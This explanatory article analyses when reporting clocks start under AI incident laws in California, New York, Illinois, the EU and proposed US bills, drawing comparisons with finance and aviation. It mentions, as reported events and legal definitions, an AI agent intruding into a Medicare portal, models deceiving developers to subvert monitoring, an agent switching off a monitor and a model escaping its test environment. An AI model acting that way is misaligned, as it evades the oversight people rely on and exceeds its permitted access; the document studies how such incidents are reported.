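# When an AI incident counts as determined for mandatory reporting

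## What starts a reporting clock

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's AI agents intruded into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare about the intrusion on 10 September. Mandatory incident reporting laws address such delays by requiring a company to tell a public authority about an incident within a fixed time. Airlines, drug makers, banks and operators of computer networks have had such duties for years, and the EU, California, New York and Illinois have now written them for AI developers. Every such law has to name a reporting trigger, the fact or state of knowledge that starts the clock. The choice of trigger can matter more than the number of hours or days that follow it.

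Governments want incident reports for several reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers incident reporting under the EU's general AI law, lists aims including early warning, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns while they are still small, and clear accountability for AI providers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts more weight on learning. Reports from developers and users narrow the gap between what industry and government know, and they reveal harms that regulators hadn't thought to list. The best figures on how authorities use reports come from finance. In a 2022 survey of financial authorities, which the Financial Stability Board ran for its *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), 96% used reports to understand sector-wide incidents or coordinate the response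 to them, 87% to help manage the effects on the institutions involved, and 78% to look for weaknesses in their own rules, while only 13% took part in the technical repair.

These purposes call for different timing. A warning becomes less useful with each hour of delay, and it may still be worth having if it is only partly right. Someone who wants to learn from an incident would rather have a correct account of the cause in two months than a guess tomorrow. Accountability depends on a starting date that an outsider can check.

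### The parts of a reporting duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists four things that a reporting system must specify: the events to report, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. It does not list timing. A reporting clock is easier to understand if the duty is divided into five parts: what must have happened, who must know of it, how sure they must be, how long they then have to report, and what the report must contain.

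Some definitions of an incident cover only harm that has occurred, while others include events that merely raised the risk of harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's definition mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is harmed. Many definitions also have a causal element, such as requiring that an AI system led to the harm. Someone must then establish that link (causal attribution) before anyone can be certain that the incident meets the definition. The paper also lists as open questions when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Until these are settled, a clock that runs from the event has no agreed starting point.

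*Who must know.* Information about an incident may be spread across a company, and the important part may be known only to a support desk or an engineer on night shift. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), tells organisations that their duty to consider whether a data breach is reportable starts when they become aware of the underlying incident, even if nobody has yet referred it to the privacy or security team. This is relevant to AI because people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in an analysis of generative AI cloud service failures by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues. People outside the company may also see signs of trouble, such as staff at a cloud provider or at a customer that has built the model into its own product. Some laws go further and treat a firm as knowing whatever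 it would have learned by taking reasonable care, which is called constructive knowledge.

The reporting window is the time allowed between the trigger and the report. Regulators can write it as "immediately", "within 6 hours", or a combination such as "without delay, but no later than 24 hours". The FSB expects that a firm told to report immediately may delay while it works out what has happened, and that a firm given a fixed deadline will tend to report close to it.

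*What the report must contain.* The more a report has to explain, the later it can reasonably be due. The FSB therefore advises splitting reporting into stages. An initial notice, filed before the facts are settled, gives the time of detection, possible causes, the services affected, the first steps taken and a contact person. Later reports add detail, and a final one sets out the root cause. The European Commission's template for AI incidents is similar, with the likely cause given at the start and the definitive cause in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues contrast it with proposals from the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which call for detailed causal categories from the outset. Requiring a firm to name a cause in its first report gives it a good reason to delay reporting until it has found one.

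### Five triggers in order of certainty

Reporting triggers differ in how sure the firm must be before the clock starts. They range from rules that start the clock regardless of what the firm knows to rules that start it only once the firm has reached a conclusion. Financial regulation has examples of every step in this range, and the FSB collected the wording of the following ones in 2022.

An **event trigger** depends on what happened, not on its cause or the firm's conclusions. Bank Indonesia gave payment companies one hour from the moment a disruption occurred. Under such a rule, the deadline can pass before anyone notices the problem. The FSB still sees a possible benefit, because the rule gives firms a reason to invest in detection.

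**Discovery**, which many laws call awareness, is the moment the firm learns that an event has occurred, even if it has not yet assessed the event. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, asked for reports within two to six hours of detection. Laws differ on how certain the firm must be and on whose knowledge counts.

**Suspicion** is weaker than belief. It exists when the facts make a reportable event, or a causal link, a real possibility. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority expected banks to report "suspected or confirmed" cyber attacks that might cause certain losses. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority applies a similar trigger to AI, instructing reporting bodies to file when they suspect the use of generative AI or deepfakes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

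**Reasonable belief** exists when the known facts would lead a reasonable person to think that a reportable event has occurred. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required exchanges and similar market systems to notify it immediately once responsible staff had "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a covered event had occurred. The test depends on the facts the firm has, so a firm meets it even if it declines to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

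**Determination** is the firm's own conclusion that an event occurred and that it meets the legal definition. The European Banking Authority gave payment companies four hours to report a major incident, starting when they classified it as major, regardless of how much staff knew before then.

At each step in this order, the firm is more certain that there is something to report. The steps can happen close together. A firm that finds a ransom note on every screen in the building goes from ignorance to reasonable belief in about a minute. More time passes between steps when the event is easy to see but its meaning is not, or when the firm can see harm but not its cause.

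Some reporting duties begin before an incident occurs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that guidance for Korea's financial sector treats a concern that an incident may occur as enough for a report. Britain's bank regulators require notice of serious matters that "may occur in the foreseeable future". In the United States, a federal review of cyber incident rules found that some are triggered by the mere possibility of an adverse effect, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023).

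The FSB uses a coarser scheme of occurrence, detection and threshold triggers. A threshold trigger starts the clock when an incident's effects pass a set level of seriousness. Very few of the authorities the FSB surveyed used occurrence triggers, and the rest divided about evenly between detection and thresholds. The threshold group is too broad here because it includes rules that can start the clock at different points. The European Banking Authority's rule started it when the firm classified the incident. A European Central Bank rule had a two-hour clock that could start as soon as a bank could reasonably assume that an incident would pass the threshold, which may be well before the bank has classified anything.

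### Adding up the delay

The time that matters to the public runs from the event to the report. Call it the notification lag:

**notification lag = detection lag + inquiry lag + time used of the reporting window**

The detection lag is the time from the event to its discovery. The inquiry lag is the time from discovery to the trigger. During the inquiry lag, the firm is investigating and no reporting clock is running.

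In a hypothetical case, a reportable event happens on day 0, and the firm receives an alert about it on day 10. By day 14, the evidence supports a reasonable belief that the event is reportable. On day 40, the firm determines that it is. The table shows when the report is due under three rules, assuming the firm uses its full window.

| Rule | Detection lag | Inquiry lag | Window | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
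| 15 days from discovery | 10 days | 0 days | 15 days | Day 25 |
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | 10 days | 4 days | 3 days | Day 17 |
| 72 hours from determination | 10 days | 30 days | 3 days | Day 43 |

Two of these rules have the same 72-hour window, but their reports arrive 26 days apart. The rule with the longest window, 15 days, produces a report 18 days sooner than the rule that allows 72 hours from determination. A short window can therefore produce a late report, and comparing reporting laws by their windows alone will rank them wrongly.

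Despite the zero in the first row, the firm still carries out its inquiry, but it does so inside the reporting window and must report on day 25 with the work unfinished. If the clock starts at the event, the time taken to detect it also counts toward the deadline. A 15-day deadline would then fall on day 15, five days after the alert, and a 72-hour deadline would fall on day 3, a week before the firm knew anything.

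If the firm takes until day 100 to reach its determination, the determination deadline moves to day 103 and the other two stay where they were. If instead the alert comes 50 days later and everything after it shifts by the same amount, all three deadlines fall 50 days later, because none of these rules limits how long a firm can take to notice an incident.

It makes sense to pair short reporting windows with demanding triggers, because a firm that has already judged an incident to be serious has done part of the assessment. The FSB therefore suggests shorter windows in that case and longer ones where the clock starts at occurrence or detection. Its survey found a slight tendency in that direction. However, people quote the short window, and the statute gives no length for the inquiry that comes before it.

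Real delays can be much longer than the invented ones. One Australian operator in mining or manufacturing took 520 days to identify a data breach and another 84 to report it, according to Resources Review's *Mining sector sees delays in discovery, reporting of data breaches*. A clock starting at discovery could have shortened only the last 84 days. Elsewhere, most of the delay comes after discovery. Auditors found that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had reported 117 of 165 data breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Neither set of figures separates time spent on genuine investigation from time that passed after the investigation was finished.

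An authority needs dates to separate the detection lag from the inquiry lag. The European Commission's template for AI incidents has fields for when the incident started, when it ended and when it was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not formally defined them; the end, for instance, could be the day the firm fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The detection lag is the time between the start and detection dates. To work out the inquiry lag, an authority would also need to know when the firm formed its belief or made its determination.

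### Needless reports and late ones

Early reports are a burden, so not every law uses the lowest trigger available. If the clock starts when a firm suspects an incident, the firm will more often report something that proves to be nothing, or that the law doesn't cover. Waiting until the firm has determined that an incident occurred reduces these needless reports, but more real incidents are then reported late or never.

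Needless reports are common even under ordinary privacy law. The OAIC (2025) counted 211 notifications in 2024, or 18.6% of the total, that the law had not required. Each one takes the regulator time to read, and the burden on the firm can be larger because the people who write the report are often the people trying to stop the damage. The FSB worked through the case of one very large bank with operations in Europe and the United States. In the first 72 hours of an incident that triggered all its duties, the bank would have to speak to at least five authorities, issue 7 to 13 written reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details into 5 to 9 online portals. Overlapping rules multiply the burden of every false alarm, and the United States alone had 52 federal cyber reporting requirements in effect or proposed in 2023, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber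 Incident Reporting* (2023). AI developers also use automated monitors that raise large numbers of alerts for people to check, and Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance between sensitivity and overload to get harder as systems grow.

When a report is late, the authority cannot promptly warn other firms exposed to the same fault, and in finance it may lose the chance to calm the public before an incident becomes a crisis. Under a determination trigger, a report may never come, because the clock doesn't start if the inquiry ends without a conclusion.

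A law can set a lower trigger for reporting when firms can file early and be wrong with fewer consequences. Firms "need not wait for absolute certainty", according to the FSB. They can report an incident that looks likely to qualify and downgrade it later, so a mistaken early report requires only a short form and a correction. The FSB also lists worry about reputation and closer scrutiny among the reasons firms report late. India has tried to reduce that worry. Reports to its planned national AI incident database are to carry no threat of penalty, and separate recommendations for its financial sector call for "a tolerant, good-faith approach", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

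The balance is hard to judge from a regulator's own records, because they include needless reports but not missing ones. The Australian regulator counted the needless reports it received. To find missing reports, an authority has to investigate, for example by inspecting a firm and comparing the incidents in its internal log with those it reported, a check the FSB recommends.

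## The triggers in AI incident laws

Three US states have passed laws requiring the companies that train the largest AI models to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law closely follows the other two in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must report any "critical safety incident", a term with a four-part definition.

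California starts the reporting clock at discovery and Illinois at reasonable belief, while New York names both reasonable belief and determination. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting window with the severity-tiered windows in California and in the EU's code of practice, but that comparison does not cover the triggers.

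### California: 15 days from discovery

California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office runs a confidential portal for developers and members of the public.

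The reporting section does not define discovery. A firm might discover a critical safety incident when it learns of an event that meets the legal definition, even if nobody there has checked whether it does. Or it might discover the incident only when it knows that the event meets the definition, which would make discovery the same as determination. The hypothetical firm receives an alert on day 10 and reaches its determination on day 40, so its California report is due on day 25 under the first reading and day 55 under the second.

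The statute gives some support to both dates. Fifteen days is a long time for a firm that has already finished its assessment, and a firm may amend its report when it learns more. This suggests that lawmakers expected firms to report with questions still open. But the report must explain why the incident qualifies as critical, and a firm can't easily do that before it has decided that it does. The earlier date fits the wording better, though a firm that waited could argue for the later one.

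The section has no rule that a firm counts as knowing what it would have found with reasonable care, and it sets no limit on the time between the event and its discovery. Outsiders also have little evidence of how developers read the word in practice, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised.

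The deadline is shorter in emergencies. Once a developer discovers that an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois have nearly identical wording. In all three states, discovery triggers this duty, regardless of what triggers the ordinary report.

### New York: determination "or" reasonable belief

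Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026) requires a frontier developer to report within 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because the statute does not add "whichever is earlier", the meaning of "or" is open to dispute.

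By the time a firm determines that an incident occurred, it will normally have reasonably believed so for some time. The belief clock should therefore start and expire first. For the hypothetical firm, it expires on day 17 and the determination clock on day 43.

If the earlier deadline applies, the firm must report by day 17, and its conclusion on day 40 doesn't change that deadline. If the firm may choose, it can wait until day 43. Hardly any firm would then use the belief clock, so that half of the sentence would have almost no effect. A firm could also put off its determination indefinitely and claim that its deadline had not yet arrived.

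A firm facing a penalty would point to the grammar, since an instruction to do something within one period or within another can ordinarily be satisfied by meeting either. But American courts generally avoid a reading that leaves part of a statute with no effect.

The earlier-deadline reading has a redundancy problem of its own, because it leaves the determination clock with little to do. It does leave it something, though:

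- A cautious firm might classify an event as critical on facts that fall short of a reasonable belief. Its determination would then start the clock when nothing else had.
- A determination tends to leave a dated record, such as the minutes of a meeting. The moment at which the facts became sufficient is something lawyers argue about afterwards. A regulator that can't prove an earlier belief may still be able to prove the determination.
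- The belief clock depends on what "the frontier developer" learns, but the statute refers only to "a determination", without naming who makes it. A finding by an outside investigator might arguably count.

The better reading is that the earlier deadline governs, because both halves of the sentence then have some effect. If the firm could choose, only one half would. This reading is untested because the law is not yet in force.

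A firm doesn't need to be certain before it reports, and it may amend its report later. However, the reporting period triggered by the firm's belief starts only when the firm has actually learned the facts. The section has no rule about facts the firm would have found by looking harder, so a firm that investigates slowly delays the start of that period.

The text also does not specify which facts are sufficient or whose knowledge within a company counts. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Section 1422 lets that office make regulations about which federal rules can substitute for New York's, but does not expressly let it define the trigger. Unless the office finds that power elsewhere in the Act or lawmakers amend the sentence, a court will have to decide what "or" means.

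### Illinois: reasonable belief alone

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, has the same 72-hour window and almost the same belief test, but a determination does not start the window. The hypothetical firm therefore has only one deadline, day 17. It must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and lawmakers modelled much of it on the California and New York laws. The omission of the determination clock is weak evidence of what New York's legislature meant. The borrowing might make the omission look like a correction of New York's wording, but a later law in another state can't settle what that wording meant. The omission does show that a reporting duty can work without waiting for the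 firm's conclusion.

Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent audits starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework must cover how the firm identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor can test whether the firm follows its own process, which could help uncover missed incidents. However, the 72-hour reporting duty is in a different section, and the Act does not require the auditor to check whether reports arrived on time.

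### The trigger inside the definition

Each of these clocks starts when a firm discovers, believes or determines that there has been a critical safety incident. The firm therefore has to assess every element of the term's definition, and some take much longer to establish than others. The table lists the four kinds of incident in the Illinois Act, whose definition matches California's.

| Critical safety incident | What the firm may see early | What it must investigate |
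|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | The intrusion | **Harm caused:** whether anyone was hurt, and whether the access led to it |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The harm | **Harm caused:** whether the model materially contributed, and whether the event fits the definition of catastrophic risk |
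| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | The model acting outside its limits | **Harm caused:** whether the firm had lost control, and whether that caused the injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A control that failed or a monitor that went quiet | **Deception** and **materially increased catastrophic risk** |

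Weights are the numerical values, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Their theft is on the list because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. But theft alone is not a critical safety incident in these states. If an intruder copies a model's weights and the developer notices the same afternoon, the developer does not have to file a critical safety incident report. The theft becomes reportable if someone uses the copy to injure a person eight months later, but the developer must by then have reason to connect the injury to the theft. The report must also give "the date of the critical safety incident", and the definition doesn't make clear whether that is the day of the theft or the day of the injury.

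*Catastrophic risk* is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

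The definition does not make clear how much harm must follow before such a risk has materialised. On a strict reading, nothing is reportable under this heading until the damage passes one of the two thresholds. A looser reading would include smaller harm from an event that could have been much worse. The definition also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A firm whose model was one component in a larger system may need to work out how much the model contributed to the harm before it knows whether the exclusion applies.

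Deception is the only one of the four kinds that requires no harm, so it offers the best chance of an early warning. It also involves the most judgement. An AI agent that switches off a monitor may have misled its developer, or it may have openly removed an obstacle to its task. Someone has to read the logs to find out. The firm must then decide whether the behaviour demonstrates a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. That requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the firm's own earlier assessment of the model. There may be no victim or evidence outside the company, so a regulator would find it hard to show that the firm had a reasonable belief on a particular date.

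Deception during a test counts unless the test was designed to elicit deception. For instance, the exemption should not apply if a model deceives its developer during an evaluation of its hacking skills.

Many serious events fall outside all four kinds. A model's break-in to another company's computers is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, the event amounts to a materialised catastrophic risk, or the model deceived its own developer in the way described. The same conditions determine whether the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026, met the definition.

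The definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already occurred, so a developer that has lost control of a model and expects it to injure someone tomorrow may not have to file a 24-hour report today, unless deception was involved.

Defining a reportable incident has also been difficult in cybersecurity. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer notes that the main US cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure still has no settled definition of a reportable incident, four years after Congress passed it. The reviewer argues that a duty to report critical safety incidents can't be enforced until someone defines the term.

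### The EU's Article 73: a causal trigger with an outer limit

The EU's law, by contrast, makes causal attribution part of the trigger and limits how long attribution can delay a report. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which EU lawmakers consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their providers must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises the definition in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

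In the ordinary case, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it has established neither by then. None of the three state laws sets an outer limit that applies regardless of what the firm has concluded.

The causal requirement gets weaker as incidents get more serious. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident. This wording resembles that of the EU's medical device rules. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringement" of EU law, Article 73's trigger has no causal requirement. The provider must report immediately, and no later than two days after becoming aware of the incident.

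If the evidence on day 14 shows that a causal link is reasonably likely, the hypothetical firm must report immediately under Article 73, before the day-17 deadlines in Illinois and, on the better reading, New York. If the link is still unclear, the report is due on day 25. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the firm can keep investigating after that.

The 15-day outer limit runs from awareness of "the serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as one in which the AI system led to the harm. For the limit to have any effect, awareness must begin when the provider knows of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system. If awareness began only once the provider knew that its system was a cause, as the literal wording implies, the limit would never matter, because the provider would already have to report immediately. The article doesn't define how strong the connection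 between the harm and the system must be.

It is also unclear whose awareness counts. The time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. If a hospital notices the problem first and takes 12 days to tell the provider, the provider could on one reading have only three days left, though the words "where applicable" leave room to argue otherwise.

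Under Article 73, the main investigation comes after the report. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigative work that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to experiment with changes to a faulty system therefore has a reason to contact the authorities early.

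The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after the deadline set by Article 73. In the Commission's view, an indirect causal link is enough to make an incident reportable. Latham & Watkins give the example of an AI system that produces a wrong medical analysis, where the patient is harmed only after a clinician acts on it. A loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment is another example. Under this approach, a provider can't delay its report on the ground that a human decision came between its system and the harm. It should also be able to establish a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link sooner than if it had to show that the AI was the direct cause, but it will find it harder to rule out a link.

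The consultation on the Commission's draft guidance closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set for Article 73. The guidance, draft or final, can't bind the courts. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 covers only those systems, so postponing the rules that define them would leave it with little to apply to, even if its own date stayed the same.

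### General-purpose models in the EU

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall mainly under a separate part of the Act. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It sets no deadline in days. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty, though Latham & Watkins suggest that companies subject to both articles can use the guidance as a reference.

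The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply. CSIS notes that the deadlines depend on severity. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply if the company has established, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the event.

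The Code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's *involvement* in the incident, whereas the period under Article 73 starts with awareness of the incident itself. If a company knows at once that something went wrong but needs a month to find out that its own model was responsible, the Code's period may not start until the end of that month. However, involvement is easier to establish than causation. Server logs may show that a model was active during an intrusion long before anyone can explain what it did or why.

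The five-day category also includes incidents that the state laws leave out, such as the theft of a model's weights when nobody is injured. A developer that signed the Code could have to report a theft to the AI Office within a week, even though California would require a report only if someone was later harmed as a result.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed three federal reporting duties in the summer of 2026, each with a different deadline. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (GAAIA), as a discussion draft in June. It would give developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, as California does, but it defines such incidents much more broadly. The draft lists unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and "a failure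 of a model's risk-mitigation measures", and none of these requires injury, deception or increased catastrophic risk. A firm would therefore have less to establish before it knew it had to report. It might also have far more incidents to report, since a single successful attempt to get round a chatbot's safeguards is arguably a failure of risk mitigation.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, says the bill would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents. These include attempts by a model to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, so a failed attempt could count. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours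 to tell Congress. The hypothetical firm, alerted on day 10, would have to report by day 17. Its Illinois deadline falls on the same day, although the Illinois window is less than half as long. This assumes that discovery means learning of the event, which is as open to argument here as in California.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the main oversight provisions of GAAIA as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It replaces the draft's 15 days from discovery with 72 hours from reasonable belief, in wording close to that of the Illinois law. It also returns to a four-part definition, but access to weights and loss of control count even if no one is hurt. The 24-hour duty could therefore apply before anyone is injured, which it usually can't under the state laws. The other two categories still require actual harm from a catastrophic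 risk or, for deception, a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bill does not define "loss of control", so firms and regulators could disagree about whether a model that leaves its test environment for an hour qualifies. At least one sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, had that kind of event in mind. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, she mentions an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and argues that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors".

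The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of 9 September. If the bill passes, it could displace the state triggers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

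Even without that provision, a federal rule could replace the state reporting deadlines in practice. All three state laws let developers comply by following a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits. A rule of 72 hours from reasonable belief would easily match the New York and Illinois deadlines. GAAIA's 15 days from discovery would be harder to call equivalent.

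### Penalties and the rules side by side

The penalty for a late report depends on how a law counts violations. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no civil penalty under the Act if they don't. California also limits its penalties to large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could pay up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A first report that arrives 30 days late could then cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in Illinois. A daily penalty gives firms a reason to dispute when the clock started, because each day they can move that date saves them up to $1 million.

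The maximum EU fine for breaching the reporting duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Trigger | Reporting window | Outer limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
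| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Article 73 | Causal link or its reasonable likelihood; suspicion after a death; awareness for the gravest classes | Immediately | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest classes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by severity | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
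| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million per violation per day |
| GAAIA (discussion draft) | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million per violation per day |

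## Reporting the event without its cause: aviation and automated driving

Most of the AI laws require a developer to assess harm, cause or risk before the ordinary reporting clock starts, but airlines have much less to assess. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires US aircraft operators to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident. An accident means that someone died or was seriously injured, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged, between boarding and disembarking. Operators must also immediately report any incident on a fixed list, even if nobody is hurt, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

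This is an event trigger, so the operator has to recognise what happened but doesn't have to explain it. The notice should give nine kinds of information, "if available", such as the aircraft's position, the number of people killed and the extent of the damage. The cause is not one of them. The operator files a written report within 10 days of an accident, but files one for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks.

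The NTSB then looks for the cause, which can take a year or more. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard of the UN's aviation agency ICAO, divides the work in much the same way. A state authority investigates to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame.

Event triggers suit aviation because the listed events are hard to miss. A pilot usually knows at once about a fire on board, and air traffic controllers, the airport and passengers may know soon afterwards. The detection lag is close to zero, and so is the inquiry lag, because the operator has little to find out before it reports. An airline that didn't report an event would also probably get caught.

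Filing the notice is also not an admission of fault. An airline that reports an engine fire has not admitted that its maintenance was poor or accused the engine's manufacturer, so neither company has much to dispute before the airline files the notice.

Early notice also protects the evidence. The operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of or releases them. In 2010 the NTSB added six kinds of incident to its list, including turbine failures that throw debris from an engine other than through the exhaust. Investigators had lost critical evidence because notice of such failures came late, according to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, already required reports of engine failures, but those reports did not get investigators to the wreckage in time.

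Some entries on the list do call for judgement. An operator must estimate whether damage to other property exceeds $25,000. A collision-avoidance warning counts only if the crew had to follow it to avert a substantial risk of collision. The loss of a propeller blade is exempt if contact with the ground was the only cause. An overdue aircraft must be reported if it is believed to have had an accident, even though nobody has seen one.

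### Europe: duties on the people who notice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers a wider range of occurrences, including ones that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrects them. It puts the first duty to report on individuals, including pilots in command, air traffic controllers, people who design or maintain aircraft, and the ground crews who fuel and load them. Each must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. The report normally goes to the person's own organisation, which must tell the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence itself. A report can reach the authority six days after a mechanic first saw the problem.

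In aviation, a mechanic who finds a cracked part has three days to report it, regardless of what management knows. This largely settles whose knowledge counts, a question New York's AI law leaves open.

The European reporting deadline runs from when a person becomes aware of the occurrence, so the event alone does not start it. But the person only has to be aware of an occurrence in a published category that may pose a significant risk, and the detailed analysis comes later. If the organisation's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send any preliminary results within 30 days of the original report. Final results are due, in principle, within three months.

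People are slow to report their own mistakes if they could lose their job or licence for doing so. The regulation therefore bars authorities and organisations from using reports to attribute blame, and national databases may not contain reporters' names. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of what a report contains. Subject to national criminal law, states may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard for an obvious risk. The regulation calls this balance "just culture".

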